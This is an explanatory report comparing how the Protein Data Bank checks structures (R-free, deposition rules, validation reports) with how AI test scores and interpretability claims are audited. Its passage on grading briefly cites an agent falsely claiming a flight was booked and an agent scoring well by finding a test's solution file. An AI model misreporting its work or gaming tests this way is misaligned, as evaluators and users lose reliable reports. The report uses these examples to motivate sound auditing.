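# Lessons from Structural Databases for Auditing AI Evaluation and Interpretability Results

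## How protein structures and AI test results are produced and checked

Structural biology is the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules of the cell. Structural biologists place their results in a shared public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), along with the underlying measurements and a description of their methods, all in a fixed format. They call this deposition. Software at the archive computes a quality report on each entry, and other scientists have used the deposited data to find many errors and some frauds.

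Outsiders also have to take AI researchers' published results partly on trust, both the scores from tests of what a model can do and the claims about how it works inside. Some researchers have begun to build shared archives for the scores, but practices vary widely. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Whether AI researchers can borrow from structural biologists depends on how each field turns raw observations into published results and what it can check them against.

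### From crystal to structure model

Most structures in the archive come from X-ray crystallography. The experimenter grows a crystal, in which a very large number of copies of the protein line up in a repeating pattern, and fires a narrow beam of X-rays at it. Electrons in the crystal scatter the X-rays, and a detector records a regular array of spots, or reflections. *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value*, a guide from RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch, explains that working back from the spots to the electrons takes two numbers for each reflection. These are the amplitude of the scattered wave, which follows from the brightness of the spot, and its phase, or position in its cycle. Together they make up a complex number called the structure factor. But in everyday use, "structure factors" means the processed measurements that crystallographers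 deposit with their result.

The detector does not record the phases, so crystallographers have to estimate them. They may add heavy metal atoms to the crystal and compare the patterns with and without them, or tune the X-rays to atoms such as selenium that scatter unusually. Often they take starting phases from a previously solved structure. Terwilliger and Bricogne (2014), in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, warn that this causes "model bias", where the map can show incorrect features of the assumed structure.

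Amplitudes and phases together give an electron density map, which shows how concentrated the electrons are at each point in three-dimensional space. The crystallographer builds the protein's chain of amino acids into the map, and refinement software then shifts the atoms to fit the measurements better while keeping the chemistry reasonable. The result is a list of atom positions. Crystallographers call it a "model", but this report uses "structure model" to distinguish it from an AI model.

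A structure model is therefore an interpretation of the data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes how two trained crystallographers worked. They first looked for large blobs of density that might be bulky side chains, then used those to find their place in the amino-acid sequence. A few times they had to reverse the direction of the chain. Kleywegt (2009) writes in *On vital aid* that no two crystallographers will ever produce identical final models from the same data. He also doubts that the field's first fifty years produced a single structure that nobody could improve.

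Resolution, the level of detail in the diffraction pattern, mostly determines how much room there is for interpretation. Crystallographers measure it in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), and smaller values mean finer detail. At about 1 Å every atom is easy to see in the map. At 3 Å or worse the map shows only the basic contours of the chain, and crystallographers have to infer where the atoms are. *To B or not to B* (Merritt, 2012) compares the number of measurements with the number of adjustable parameters in the model. A typical model has four parameters per atom, three for its position and one for how far it is smeared out. At 2 Å there are about eight measurements per atom, or two per parameter. The number of measurements is inversely proportional to the cube of the resolution, so at 3 Å there are only about 2.4 for the same four parameters. Refinement is still possible because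 the software adds outside knowledge about how atoms bond.

### R and R-free

The traditional measure of how well a structure model fits its data is the R value:

R = Σ| |Fobs| − |Fcalc| | / Σ|Fobs|

Here |Fobs| is the measured amplitude of a reflection, |Fcalc| is the amplitude that the structure model would produce, and the sums run over the reflections. A perfect fit gives 0. According to RCSB PDB, atoms scattered at random give about 0.63, and a typical published structure gives about 0.20.

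R is an unreliable check on a model because refinement works to lower it. Kleywegt (2006) notes in *Model versus experimental data* that a crystallographer can lower R almost at will by adding parameters or discarding measurements. Researchers have deliberately traced a protein chain backwards through the density and still refined the result to a respectable R.

Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). Before refinement, the crystallographer sets aside some of the reflections, typically 5 to 10 per cent, and the software never fits the model to them. R-free is calculated in the same way as R, but only over those reflections. In the invented example below, the second structure model has more adjustable parameters than the first.

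| Reflection | Use | Measured amplitude | First structure model | Second structure model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fitting | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 2 | fitting | 80 | 95 | 84 |
| 3 | fitting | 70 | 55 | 66 |
| 4 | fitting | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| 5 | held out | 60 | 48 | 45 |
| 6 | held out | 40 | 52 | 53 |

The first structure model's errors on the four fitted reflections add up to 60 out of 300, so R is 0.20. The second model's errors add up to 15, which lowers R to 0.05. But on the two held-out reflections, the errors rise from 24 out of 100 to 28, and R-free rises from 0.24 to 0.28, because the second model's extra parameters have fitted noise.

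Merritt compared two descriptions of atomic motion for a 3 Å protein structure with 2,262 amino acids. The first used 120 parameters for the whole structure, and the second gave every atom its own parameter. R was nearly the same for both, but R-free was considerably higher for the second, and he rejected it.

R-free is normally slightly higher than R. About four in five entries in RCSB PDB's *PDB Data Distribution by R-free* fall between 0.18 and 0.28, and Brünger advised treating anything above 0.40 with caution. A good R-free does not guarantee a correct structure. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* calls the measure "not foolproof" because a wrong structure had a passable R-free.

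### From task to score

An AI evaluation starts with a set of tasks, each with an input and a criterion for success. Software called the harness gives the tasks to the model and collects its outputs. A model acting as an agent, using tools over many steps, also needs a scaffold, which is code that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. The full log of one attempt is called the transcript. A grader marks each attempt, and the harness combines the marks into a score.

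Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses flight booking to show how grading can go wrong. An agent may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the message would pass the agent, but querying the database would reveal the failure. Graders can also fail an agent that did well. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

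AI test results also involve interpretation, much of it in the grading. Evaluators can grade with fixed code, which is cheap and repeatable but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. They can also use a second AI model, which can grade free text but varies from run to run, or pay people to grade. How they combine the marks matters just as much. An agent that succeeds at a task three times in four has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in all three. Evaluators publish both kinds of figure.

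Evaluators also tune, rewriting prompts and adjusting settings to bring out what a model can do. They risk fitting to the test, just as crystallographers risk overfitting when they refine a structure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, addresses this risk in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends using a handful of items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final reported run. It calls tuning on the items that supply the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

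This split is the closest equivalent to R-free in AI evaluation, but it protects against less. It guards against the evaluator tuning to the test questions, but the developer may have trained the AI model on the benchmark's questions long before the evaluator split them. R-free doesn't have this problem, because a crystal can't be trained on its reflections. The usual defence is to keep questions or answers private, and NIST has started a programme that tests AI models on blind data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

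### From activations to a claim about a mechanism

Interpretability research instead tries to establish, in the words of *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), "which algorithm a network implements". A neural network turns its input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Researchers record these on chosen inputs, look for a component whose activity correlates with something meaningful, and then claim that the component has a particular function. For example, they might claim that a few components pick out the name that should come next in "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to". They call such a group a circuit.

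Researchers mainly test a claim like this by switching one component off, or replacing its activations with those from another input, and measuring how much the output changes. This is easier than crystallography in one respect, because a researcher with access to the network can read every activation exactly, whereas diffraction measurements lose the phases. The weak step is inferring the component's job from the change in output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that interfering with any component the network needs for fluent text will change a measurement that depends on text, so a fair comparison uses other components of the same kind from the same layer. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a component can also affect behaviour and contain readable information about a quantity without having the role that researchers assigned to it.

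### Five kinds of check

A format check shows whether a record is complete and well formed. For a crystal structure, software can confirm that the deposited data file has an index and an amplitude for each reflection. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of check for a shared repository of AI evaluation results. Each record in the repository contains one published result with its settings and outputs. The repository's software checks new records for required fields and correct data types, so it would accept an invented score entered in the right field.

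Plausibility checks compare a result with what is known from other sources. A carbon–carbon bond of an unheard-of length in a structure model probably indicates a fitting error. Anthropic gives a similar rule of thumb for agents, which is that if a leading AI model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

A data check compares a result with the data it came from. Anyone with the structure factors and the structure model can recompute R and compare it with the published value. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to regrade the saved transcripts, which can also reveal that an agent scored well by finding the solution file in its test environment.

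Cross-record checks need at least two entries. They can reveal a contradiction, but someone still has to find its cause. Around 1990 crystallographers had two incompatible structure models of the small subunit of RuBisCO, the enzyme with which plants capture carbon dioxide, one from Los Angeles and one from Uppsala. The Los Angeles group had essentially traced the chain backwards. In AI, Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, for which different sources gave scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Neither score was a mistake, because the two groups had used different evaluation harnesses.

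Replication means getting the result again from new data or a new run. For a protein structure, this takes a new crystal and new measurements. For an AI test, it means running the model through the test again. This is far less work, but the International Network cautions that outputs vary between runs even at settings meant to remove randomness, and that different providers may serve the same AI model with materially different abilities.

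### Checking without the right answer

Crystallographers check protein structures without being able to look up the right one. *The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* (Hopkins, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2026) states that ground truth, the right answer known independently of the method under test, does not currently exist for real crystal data. Structure models usually disagree with the measurements by about four times the measurement error, so even good models leave something out.

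Hopkins and colleagues needed a known correct structure to study errors, so they made one. They took a small scorpion toxin, wrote down a structure in which the protein takes two slightly different shapes, computed the diffraction data it would give and added realistic noise. Then they introduced mistakes. When they swapped a single atom between the two shapes and refined again, the error was much clearer in the chemistry than in the fit to the data. R-free rose only from 0.031 to 0.034, but one chemical bond came out 11 standard deviations too long.

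In ordinary work, where nobody knows the correct structure, crystallographers check a model against measurements that played no part in the fitting and against regularities that other people established on other molecules, such as standard bond lengths and angles. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011) traces these standards to a database of small-molecule crystals, where atoms are much easier to locate. The typical spread of a bond length is about 0.02 Å and sometimes as little as 0.005 Å, far finer than any protein data set can resolve.

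Kleywegt distinguishes weak tests from strong ones, which matters for any attempt to copy the system. Checking bond lengths is a weak test if refinement software has already pushed the bonds towards their standard lengths, because good results then show only that the software worked. A strong test compares the model with information that nobody used in building it. Examples are R-free and the pattern of twists along the protein's backbone, which refinement rarely controls. In well-determined structures, only about one amino acid in 2,000 has twists outside the usual range.

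AI evaluators are better off in one respect, because most of their tasks come with an answer key. If the key is correct, they have ground truth for each question. They have no ground truth for what the score is supposed to measure, such as skill at graduate-level science, so the International Network asks them to define what they are measuring in advance and justify their choice of test. They also have little that could serve the purpose bond lengths serve in checking protein structures. AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but nobody has measured such regularities nearly as precisely as chemists have measured bond lengths.

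Interpretability researchers have less to check their results against. They can test a claim on held-out inputs, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes robustness on held-out data in its guidelines for circuit claims. But they usually have no answer key for what the components of a trained network do. *The price of knowing how a network computes* observes that there is also no theory yet of which claims about a network's workings a finite experiment can establish.

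## The Protein Data Bank and how depositing data became compulsory

Anyone can now run a data check on a new crystal structure because the Protein Data Bank holds its structure factors (the experimental measurements) alongside the structure model. Crystallographers founded the archive in 1971, and by the late 1990s almost all journals required authors to deposit their structure models. But the archive accepted crystal structures without structure factors until 2008.

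### From seven structures to 250,000

Laboratories used to exchange structures on punched cards, with one card for each atom, so a protein the size of myoglobin took more than a thousand. In *The Protein Data Bank* (2008), Helen Berman recounts that she and other young crystallographers discussed creating a central collection at a conference in Ottawa in 1970 and wrote a petition the following year. Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, volunteered to host an American data bank, and Olga Kennard's Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre joined from Britain. The archive was announced in October 1971. It started with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (2026).

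Deposition was voluntary, and the archive grew slowly. Its supporters wrote to or telephoned researchers who had published new papers to ask for their structure models. The field was small enough for them to know almost everyone in it, but the archive still had only 53 structures in 1979, according to *Anticipating innovations in structural biology*.

In the 1980s gene cloning let researchers make proteins in quantity, and synchrotrons gave them far more intense X-rays. Researchers solved structures faster, and biologists outside crystallography began to want them. The archive held 9,179 structures in January 1999, according to its quarterly newsletter (Protein Data Bank, 1999). In 2026 PDBe, the archive's European branch, announced that the total had reached 250,441.

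### Journals and funders set terms

Fred Richards, an early adviser to the archive, gathered a group of crystallographers who petitioned to make deposition a condition of publishing. Professional bodies set up committees of their own. The committees argued for several years, mostly about how soon authors should have to share their data.

The argument ended in a compromise. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's world body, issued its *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies*, which asked authors to deposit both the structure model and the structure factors when they published. Authors could keep the model private for up to a year after publication and the structure factors for up to four years. The IUCr accepted that they should have a chance to finish interpreting their data, but warned that valuable data could be lost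 forever if there were no limit on how long they could withhold it. It had no power over most journals, so it urged them to adopt the policy. It relied for enforcement on a sentence in each paper stating that the authors had deposited their data.

Funders had more direct power. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) made its grants conditional on sharing structural data, which Berman calls a "bold step". Its parent body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), applied the IUCr policy to its own grants from September 1992, according to a notice it published in 1999 (NIH, 1999).

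*Nature* and *Nature Structural Biology* did not adopt a matching policy until January 1996, and according to IUCr's *Coordinating Nature* (2019), their editors kept discretion over whether to require deposition at all. Having a policy also did not guarantee that anyone checked compliance. In *Making protein structure coordinates available*, Alexander Wlodawer, a crystallographer at the US National Cancer Institute, reported finding papers without deposited structure models in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. He wrote to the editors. Those at two of the journals did not reply, but those at the others did, and the authors deposited their structure models.

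Wlodawer also objected to the hold, the period in which authors could keep deposited data private. The archive then had 19 structure models of lysozyme on hold, although lysozyme is one of the most familiar proteins in crystallography. In IUCr's *Open letter*, a petition on the union's website, he complained that as many as 45 per cent of new structures were unavailable when their papers came out. Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues (1998) made the case in *Science*, in *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*. The one-year hold dated from a time when solving a structure usually took more than a year, but by 1998 crystallographers could often solve one in less. The campaigners wanted structure models released on the day of publication and structure factors held for at most one year.

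Many crystallographers disagreed. In a poll by *Nature Structural Biology*, 33 per cent opposed ending the hold on structure models, and the IUCr's own consultations suggested an even split. *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (1999), by the union's president and the chair of its commission on biological macromolecules, noted that some proteins still took many years of work and that companies might stop publishing, or move to journals that did not require deposition. It called a complete archive with short delays "arguably of more value" than an incomplete one. It recommended immediate release as the normal practice, but kept an optional hold of six months for structure models and a year for structure factors.

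By then several journals had gone further and required release on publication. In *Protein Data Bank Deposits* (1998), Joel Sussman, who ran the archive at Brookhaven, gave them much of the credit for a sudden fall in requests for one-year holds. The share of new entries with such a request had dropped from more than 75 per cent to about 20 per cent in a year. The campaigners put the share at nearer half in early 1998, so the fall may have begun before the new rules. Sussman also credited the archive for starting to let authors choose release on the day of publication instead of a fixed delay.

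In January 1999, NIH stopped allowing its grant recipients the one-year hold. NIGMS had a stricter rule for its large programme to solve protein structures in bulk. Its *Policy on Release of Structures* gave the programme's centres four weeks from completing a structure to deposit it for immediate release, along with the structure factors.

### From conclusions to evidence

Most of these disputes were about structure models, which are the crystallographer's conclusions. The IUCr had also asked for structure factors in 1989, but ten years later many journals still required only the model. The IUCr's president and commission chair wrote that "no true validation" of a published structure was possible without structure factors.

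Authors were slowly becoming more willing to deposit structure factors. In late 1998, more than half of new X-ray entries included them, up from a quarter four years earlier. Archive staff attributed this partly to a new web page that made uploading easy. They also noticed that crystallographers often used the archive to recover measurements they had lost themselves. About 2,000 of the deposited files were public, but another 1,300 were on hold, some for as long as four years.

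The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the international partnership that has run the archive since 2003, eventually made depositing the data compulsory, separately for each of the three main experimental methods. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), researchers usually study proteins in solution, and they turn the signals into restraints, which are limits on distances and angles between atoms. The positions of the signals are called chemical shifts. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers photograph frozen molecules with electrons and combine the images into a three-dimensional map.

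| Method | Data that depositors must supply | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography | structure factors | 1 February 2008 |
| NMR | restraints | 1 February 2008 |
| NMR | chemical shifts | 6 December 2010 |
| Cryo-electron microscopy | map | 6 September 2016 |

The first date comes from the current rules, wwPDB (2025), and the later two from the notices announcing the changes, wwPDB (2010) and wwPDB (2016). The IUCr asked for the evidence behind X-ray structures 19 years before the archive began refusing structures submitted without it. During those years, a reader who doubted a structure could inspect its atomic coordinates but often had to ask the authors for the measurements.

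The rule still covers only processed data. Crystallographers must deposit structure factors, but they normally don't have to deposit the diffraction images from which software calculated them. An error in that calculation can therefore be hard to trace from the archive alone. The wwPDB does ask for access to the raw data when depositors have processed their measurements in an unusual way.

### One deposition, step by step

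Suppose a laboratory in Canada has solved a crystal structure and is about to submit a paper. A member of the group opens OneDep, the archive's online deposition system, and selects the country where the group's leader works. OneDep sends Canadian entries to RCSB PDB in the United States, and other countries' entries to centres in Britain, Japan or China.

The depositor uploads the structure model and structure factors, then fills in details such as the protein's sequence, the organism it came from and how the group determined the structure. When the depositor submits the entry, OneDep automatically assigns it an accession code, which is its permanent identifier. No curator has examined the entry yet, so a code proves only that the authors have deposited something. The codes have four characters, such as 1ABC, but the wwPDB expects to run out of them by 2028 and will switch to twelve-character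 codes in July 2027.

Curators then check the chemistry, compare the sequence with other databases and standardise the names of any small molecules bound to the protein. They send the authors the processed files and a validation report, and ask about anything unusual, such as an abnormally long bond. If the authors do not reply within three weeks and no problems are outstanding, the wwPDB treats the entry as approved. If a problem remains unresolved but the paper has been published, the wwPDB still releases the entry, with a caveat attached.

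Depositors also choose when the public will see an entry. In 2025 they chose to hold 85.6 per cent of new structures until publication, release 7.5 per cent as soon as curation was complete, and hold 7.0 per cent until a particular date, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

A hold protects the authors' credit for being first. They need the accession code for their paper, but if the structure were public at that stage, a rival might publish an analysis of it before they did. During the hold, the archive gives the data only to the authors. It lists the code and status publicly, but authors can ask it to hide the title and their names, which might tell competitors what they are working on.

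Journal referees cannot get the unreleased data from the archive either. The wwPDB advises editors to ask authors for the validation report, so a referee may have to judge a structure from a summary of its quality. Referees who want to examine the measurements must ask the authors for them.

The hold on releasing an entry ends when its paper appears or a year after deposition, whichever comes first. If an entry is still unreleased after ten months, the wwPDB asks its authors whether they want to release or withdraw it. Staff also look for accession codes in new papers, including preprints, and release the matching entries. The archive releases structure models and their data together, at midnight UTC on Wednesdays. If the authors later correct the atom positions, the entry keeps its code and the archive keeps the earlier version.

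### What the archive costs and who uses it

Governments pay for most of the Protein Data Bank. The archive began with little money, and Berman mentions a $33,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation in the mid-1970s. When RCSB PDB took over from Brookhaven in the late 1990s, it had a five-year, $10 million federal award. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy still fund it. European and Japanese public bodies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, support its partners.

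In 2023 RCSB PDB budgeted about $2.8 million for taking in, checking and curating new entries, or roughly $420 for each structure it processed. It budgeted another $2.2 million for preserving the archive and $2.5 million for distributing the data. Archive staff estimate that determining all the structures again would cost $21 billion, or about $100,000 each. On those figures, processing a deposition costs less than half a per cent of what the experiment did. The advisers' *Report of July 29, 2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) notes that each curator handles twice as many entries a year as a decade ago. It also lists uncertainty over federal funding as a challenge, although RCSB PDB had recently renewed its main grant.

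Users downloaded more than 3.6 billion files from the partners' sites in 2024. Crystallographers benefit because they solve more than 90 per cent of new crystal structures by taking starting phases from an earlier or predicted structure. But they and other structural biologists now make up probably less than 1 per cent of users. Drug developers also use the archive, which had structures of about 88 per cent of the targets of the 171 new small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the archive's structures, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

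### Why authors complied

Appeals to the common good had brought in 53 structures by 1979. Journal editors had more leverage, because crystallographers wanted to publish. In 1999 the IUCr's president and commission chair recommended that no journal finally accept a paper until its authors had supplied the accession codes, and urged editors to confirm that the data had arrived. Editors can spot a missing code without knowing any crystallography. The archive's standard wording for journals, in wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals*, now requires authors to deposit both the structure model and the experimental data.

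Journal requirements explain only part of the increase in deposits. Deposits of structure factors doubled in the 1990s while many journals still did not ask for them, so easier software and changing habits clearly mattered too. By 2008, however, authors needed an accession code to publish, so the wwPDB could require structure factors before issuing one, without having to persuade each journal separately to demand them.

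The archive also accepts integrative structures, which researchers build by combining several kinds of experiment and computation. Several journals know this, but RCSB PDB's advisers reported in 2025 that there had been no push to make depositing them a condition of publication. The advisers were concerned that researchers had not agreed on a requirement, and recommended working with journals to agree on one.

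Journals cannot require data from people who do not need to publish with them. The IUCr worried about this with companies in 1999, although a few had by then begun depositing structures without publishing a paper. AI developers often do not need journals either, since they can announce test scores on their own websites.

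## The validation report issued with every protein structure

Curators send authors a validation report that summarises how well their structure performs on a fixed set of quality checks chosen by panels of specialists. The archive later publishes the report alongside the structure.

### How the panels chose

The wwPDB convened its task force on X-ray structures in April 2008, two months after it made structure factors compulsory. Crystallographers had developed their first widely used checks in the early 1990s, when the archive held only about 1,000 structures to compare a new one with. By 2011, when Read and colleagues published the task force's recommendations, the archive held more than 70,000. Several prominent structures had also turned out to be wrong or probably fabricated, and the task force wrote that its checks would have flagged all of them.

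The electron microscopy task force reported in 2012 and the NMR task force in 2013. According to *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017), all three task forces recommended checks of a structure's plausibility, its fit to the experimental data, and the data alone. In crystallography, checks of the data alone include tests for twinning, where parts of a crystal have grown in different orientations and their diffraction patterns overlap.

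The summary at the front of the report shows only a few of these results. Gore and colleagues explain that the wwPDB chose measures that refinement software does not usually optimise directly. This excludes the ordinary R value, bond lengths and bond angles.

Real proteins have tightly packed cores, so large holes inside a structure model are suspicious. The task force recommended that the summary include a score for such holes, but the software still didn't have one as of 2017. The structures that Read and colleagues thought were probably fabricated stood out clearly on this score.

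### The five headline measures

The clashscore is the number of pairs of atoms, per thousand atoms, that overlap by at least 0.4 Å without a bond between them. Refinement software already keeps the heavier atoms apart. But crystallographers have traditionally left out hydrogen atoms, which are too faint to see in most density maps, so the validation software adds them and checks for overlaps. Read and colleagues show how this can expose a mistake in an otherwise good structure at 1.7 Å. The crystallographers had fitted one side chain, the group of atoms that branches off the backbone at each amino acid, back to front, so its hydrogens overlapped with neighbouring atoms. Turning the side chain by 180 degrees removed the clashes and slightly improved the fit to the density.

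Ramachandran outliers are amino acids with an unusual twist in the backbone. Two angles describe the twist at each amino acid, and a Ramachandran plot shows one against the other. In good structures the points cluster in a few regions and leave more than half of the plot empty. The task force drew its boundary around 99.95 per cent of the points from a carefully filtered set of structures, and recommended counting anything outside it as an outlier. The summary gives outliers as a percentage of the amino acids checked.

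Side chains also have preferred shapes. A side-chain outlier has a shape that is very rare in good structures. The task force suggested a cut-off of 1 per cent, and Gore and colleagues report 0.5 per cent for the software in use in 2017.

The fourth measure is R-free, the model's disagreement with the held-out measurements. The archive recalculates it from the deposited files and prints the result next to the authors' figure. This recalculation is a useful check. Read and colleagues noted that for up to 10 per cent of entries with data, the recalculated ordinary R value differed from the published one by more than 0.05. R-free was even harder to reproduce, generally because authors had not properly marked which reflections they had held out.

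R-free is a single number for the whole structure, so it can hide a small region that fits badly. The fifth measure, RSRZ, covers one amino acid at a time. The software first calculates a local version of R, called the real-space R value:

RSR = Σ|ρobs − ρcalc| / Σ|ρobs + ρcalc|

Here ρobs is the density at a point in the map made with the experimental data, ρcalc is the density that the structure model alone would produce, and the sums run over points around the amino acid. Some kinds of amino acid usually fit worse than others. Glutamate, for instance, often sits on the protein's surface, where the density is poor. The software therefore compares each one with others of its kind at similar resolution:

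RSRZ = (RSR − average RSR for that kind) / standard deviation for that kind

Suppose glutamates at 2 Å resolution have an average RSR of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A glutamate with an RSR of 0.25 would then have an RSRZ of 2.5. A residue with an RSRZ above 2 counts as an outlier, and the summary gives the percentage of outliers.

Read and colleagues applied this measure to a structure of a botulinum toxin bound to a fragment of the protein it attacks. Only 10 per cent of the toxin's amino acids were outliers, compared with 96 and 100 per cent in the two parts of the fragment. The data contained almost no evidence of the fragment, and the researchers who had determined the structure retracted it.

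### Percentiles

Few biologists would know whether a clashscore of 20 is good or bad, so the summary shows each measure as a position on a coloured bar, from red for the worst structures to blue for the best. The position is a percentile, meaning the percentage of entries that are equal to or poorer than the structure being reported (wwPDB user guide, 2018).

Each bar has two markers. A black one compares the structure with all X-ray entries in the archive, and a white one compares it with entries at similar resolution. For the second comparison, the software uses the narrowest range of resolution that contains at least 1,000 entries. Typical values vary a great deal with resolution, as the medians that Read and colleagues calculated in 2011 make clear:

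| Measure | Median at 1.5 Å | Median at 3 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Clashscore | 8.8 | 39 |
| Ramachandran outliers | 0% | 1.7% |
| Side-chain outliers (1% cut-off) | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| R-free | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| RSRZ outliers | 2.7% | 2.7% |

A clashscore of 20 is poor for a structure at 1.5 Å and good for one at 3 Å. A referee might mainly want to know how well the authors used their data, which the white marker shows. The black marker is more useful to a biologist choosing between structures of the same protein, because even a carefully built structure at 3 Å may be too rough for the purpose. RSRZ has the same median in both columns because its calculation already adjusts for resolution.

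A structure's percentile can also fall while the structure stays the same. Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues (2020), in *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB*, give the example of an entry from 1990. On a score combining the headline measures, it beat only 36 per cent of the protein structures in the archive at the end of 2019. It would have ranked at the 69th percentile among the 416 structures deposited before it, and at the 75th with resolution also taken into account.

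The extra measures can distinguish between structures that look equally good on the traditional measures. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) compares two entries for a bacterial enzyme that removes sulphur from a component of fossil fuels. Entry 2de2 is the natural enzyme, and 2de4 is a mutant with a small molecule bound to it.

| | 2de2 | 2de4 |
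|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1.8 Å | 1.8 Å |
| R | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| R-free | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Resolution and R value give almost no reason to prefer either structure, but the two differ considerably in clashscore, Ramachandran outliers and RSRZ outliers.

### One score from several

The archive's European branch uses the percentiles to rank its search results when it has several structures of the same protein. Its score for a crystal structure is

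score = G + X − 30d

where G combines the percentiles for geometry, X combines those for R-free and RSRZ, and d is the resolution in ångströms. G and X are harmonic means. To calculate a harmonic mean, one divides the number of values by the sum of their reciprocals. The invented example below shows the effect on G.

| | Clashscore percentile | Ramachandran percentile | Side-chain percentile | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
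|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First structure | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 24.5 |
| Second structure | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first structure's harmonic mean is 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10), or 24.5. With an ordinary average, it would score slightly higher than the second structure, because its two excellent results would offset its many badly shaped side chains. Smart and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to prevent this.

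The weight given to resolution is more arbitrary. Resolution is multiplied by 30, so an improvement from 2.1 Å to 1.8 Å is worth 9 points. Smart and colleagues chose that factor by looking at how it ranked sets of entries, and they call it "somewhat subjective".

A structure with a high overall score can also have poor regions. Of 47 entries containing the protein elongin-B, the one with the best overall score has a resolution of 2.7 Å, but one of its copies of the protein has a geometric fault in a region that biologists often study separately. For that region, Smart and colleagues preferred a different entry, with a resolution of 2.0 Å.

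### Who sees the report, and when

Crystallographers can run the validation software on a public server before they deposit a structure. In 2017, they and their programs ran it there about 600 times a week. The deposition system also runs the software when they upload their files, and they must review and accept the resulting preliminary report before they can submit. The wwPDB encourages them to fix every problem in the report but does not require them to. Every page of the preliminary report is watermarked "Not For Manuscript Review", according to wwPDB (2019).

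After curation, the authors receive the official report, which is marked confidential and includes the accession code and more detail about any small molecules. This version is for editors and referees. When the archive releases the structure, it publishes a version updated for any later changes.

After the summary, the report lists individual outliers and colours each amino acid by how many kinds of geometric problem it has, from green for none to red for three or more. The report comes in a short version with at most five outliers for each measure, a full version, and a file for other software. The modelling program Coot can read that file and mark the problems on the structure.

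An outlier can be a real feature of the protein. Gore and colleagues mention an amino acid in the protein annexin that the software consistently flags for its unusual backbone twist. The amino acid helps hold a calcium ion, and the twist seems to be real. They advise authors to support such features with convincing experimental evidence.

In 2017 the journals that required the official report included *Structure*, *eLife*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, and the journals of the Nature group and the International Union of Crystallography. *Cell* and *Molecular Cell* only recommended it. The wwPDB has kept asking other journals to require it, apparently with little success. The list in wwPDB's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries*, from April 2026, is much the same as the one from 2017. It does not include *Science*, *Cell* or *PNAS*, which had published almost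 11,000 of the archive's crystal structures by the end of 2019, according to Brzezinski and colleagues.

The April 2026 announcement accompanied the latest recalculation of all the public reports, which the wwPDB normally carries out once a year. The percentiles now compare each structure with the archive as it stood on 31 December 2025. The update also fixed a fault in how the software checks the geometry of small molecules, which it does by looking up similar fragments in a database of small-molecule crystals. The company Global Phasing had noticed that the software found too few matches for groups as common as adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and therefore displayed their quality wrongly. The wwPDB traced this to a mismatch in how two programs described certain rings of atoms. Because the wwPDB recalculates every report, the correction reached old entries as well as new ones.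 The wwPDB also keeps a snapshot of the previous versions.

The reports for electron microscopy took longer to develop. Depositors have received them since January 2016, according to wwPDB, but for almost ten years the summary had no percentile for how well the structure model fitted the experimental map. *Introducing the first 3DEM Model-Map percentile slider to the wwPDB validation report* (Persikova, 2025) announced one for structures released from October 2025, and the 2026 update added it to older reports. The percentile uses the Q-score, a measure of fit that depends strongly on resolution, so wwPDB (2025) suggests also using it to check whether the reported resolution is reasonable.

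### Did the reports improve quality?

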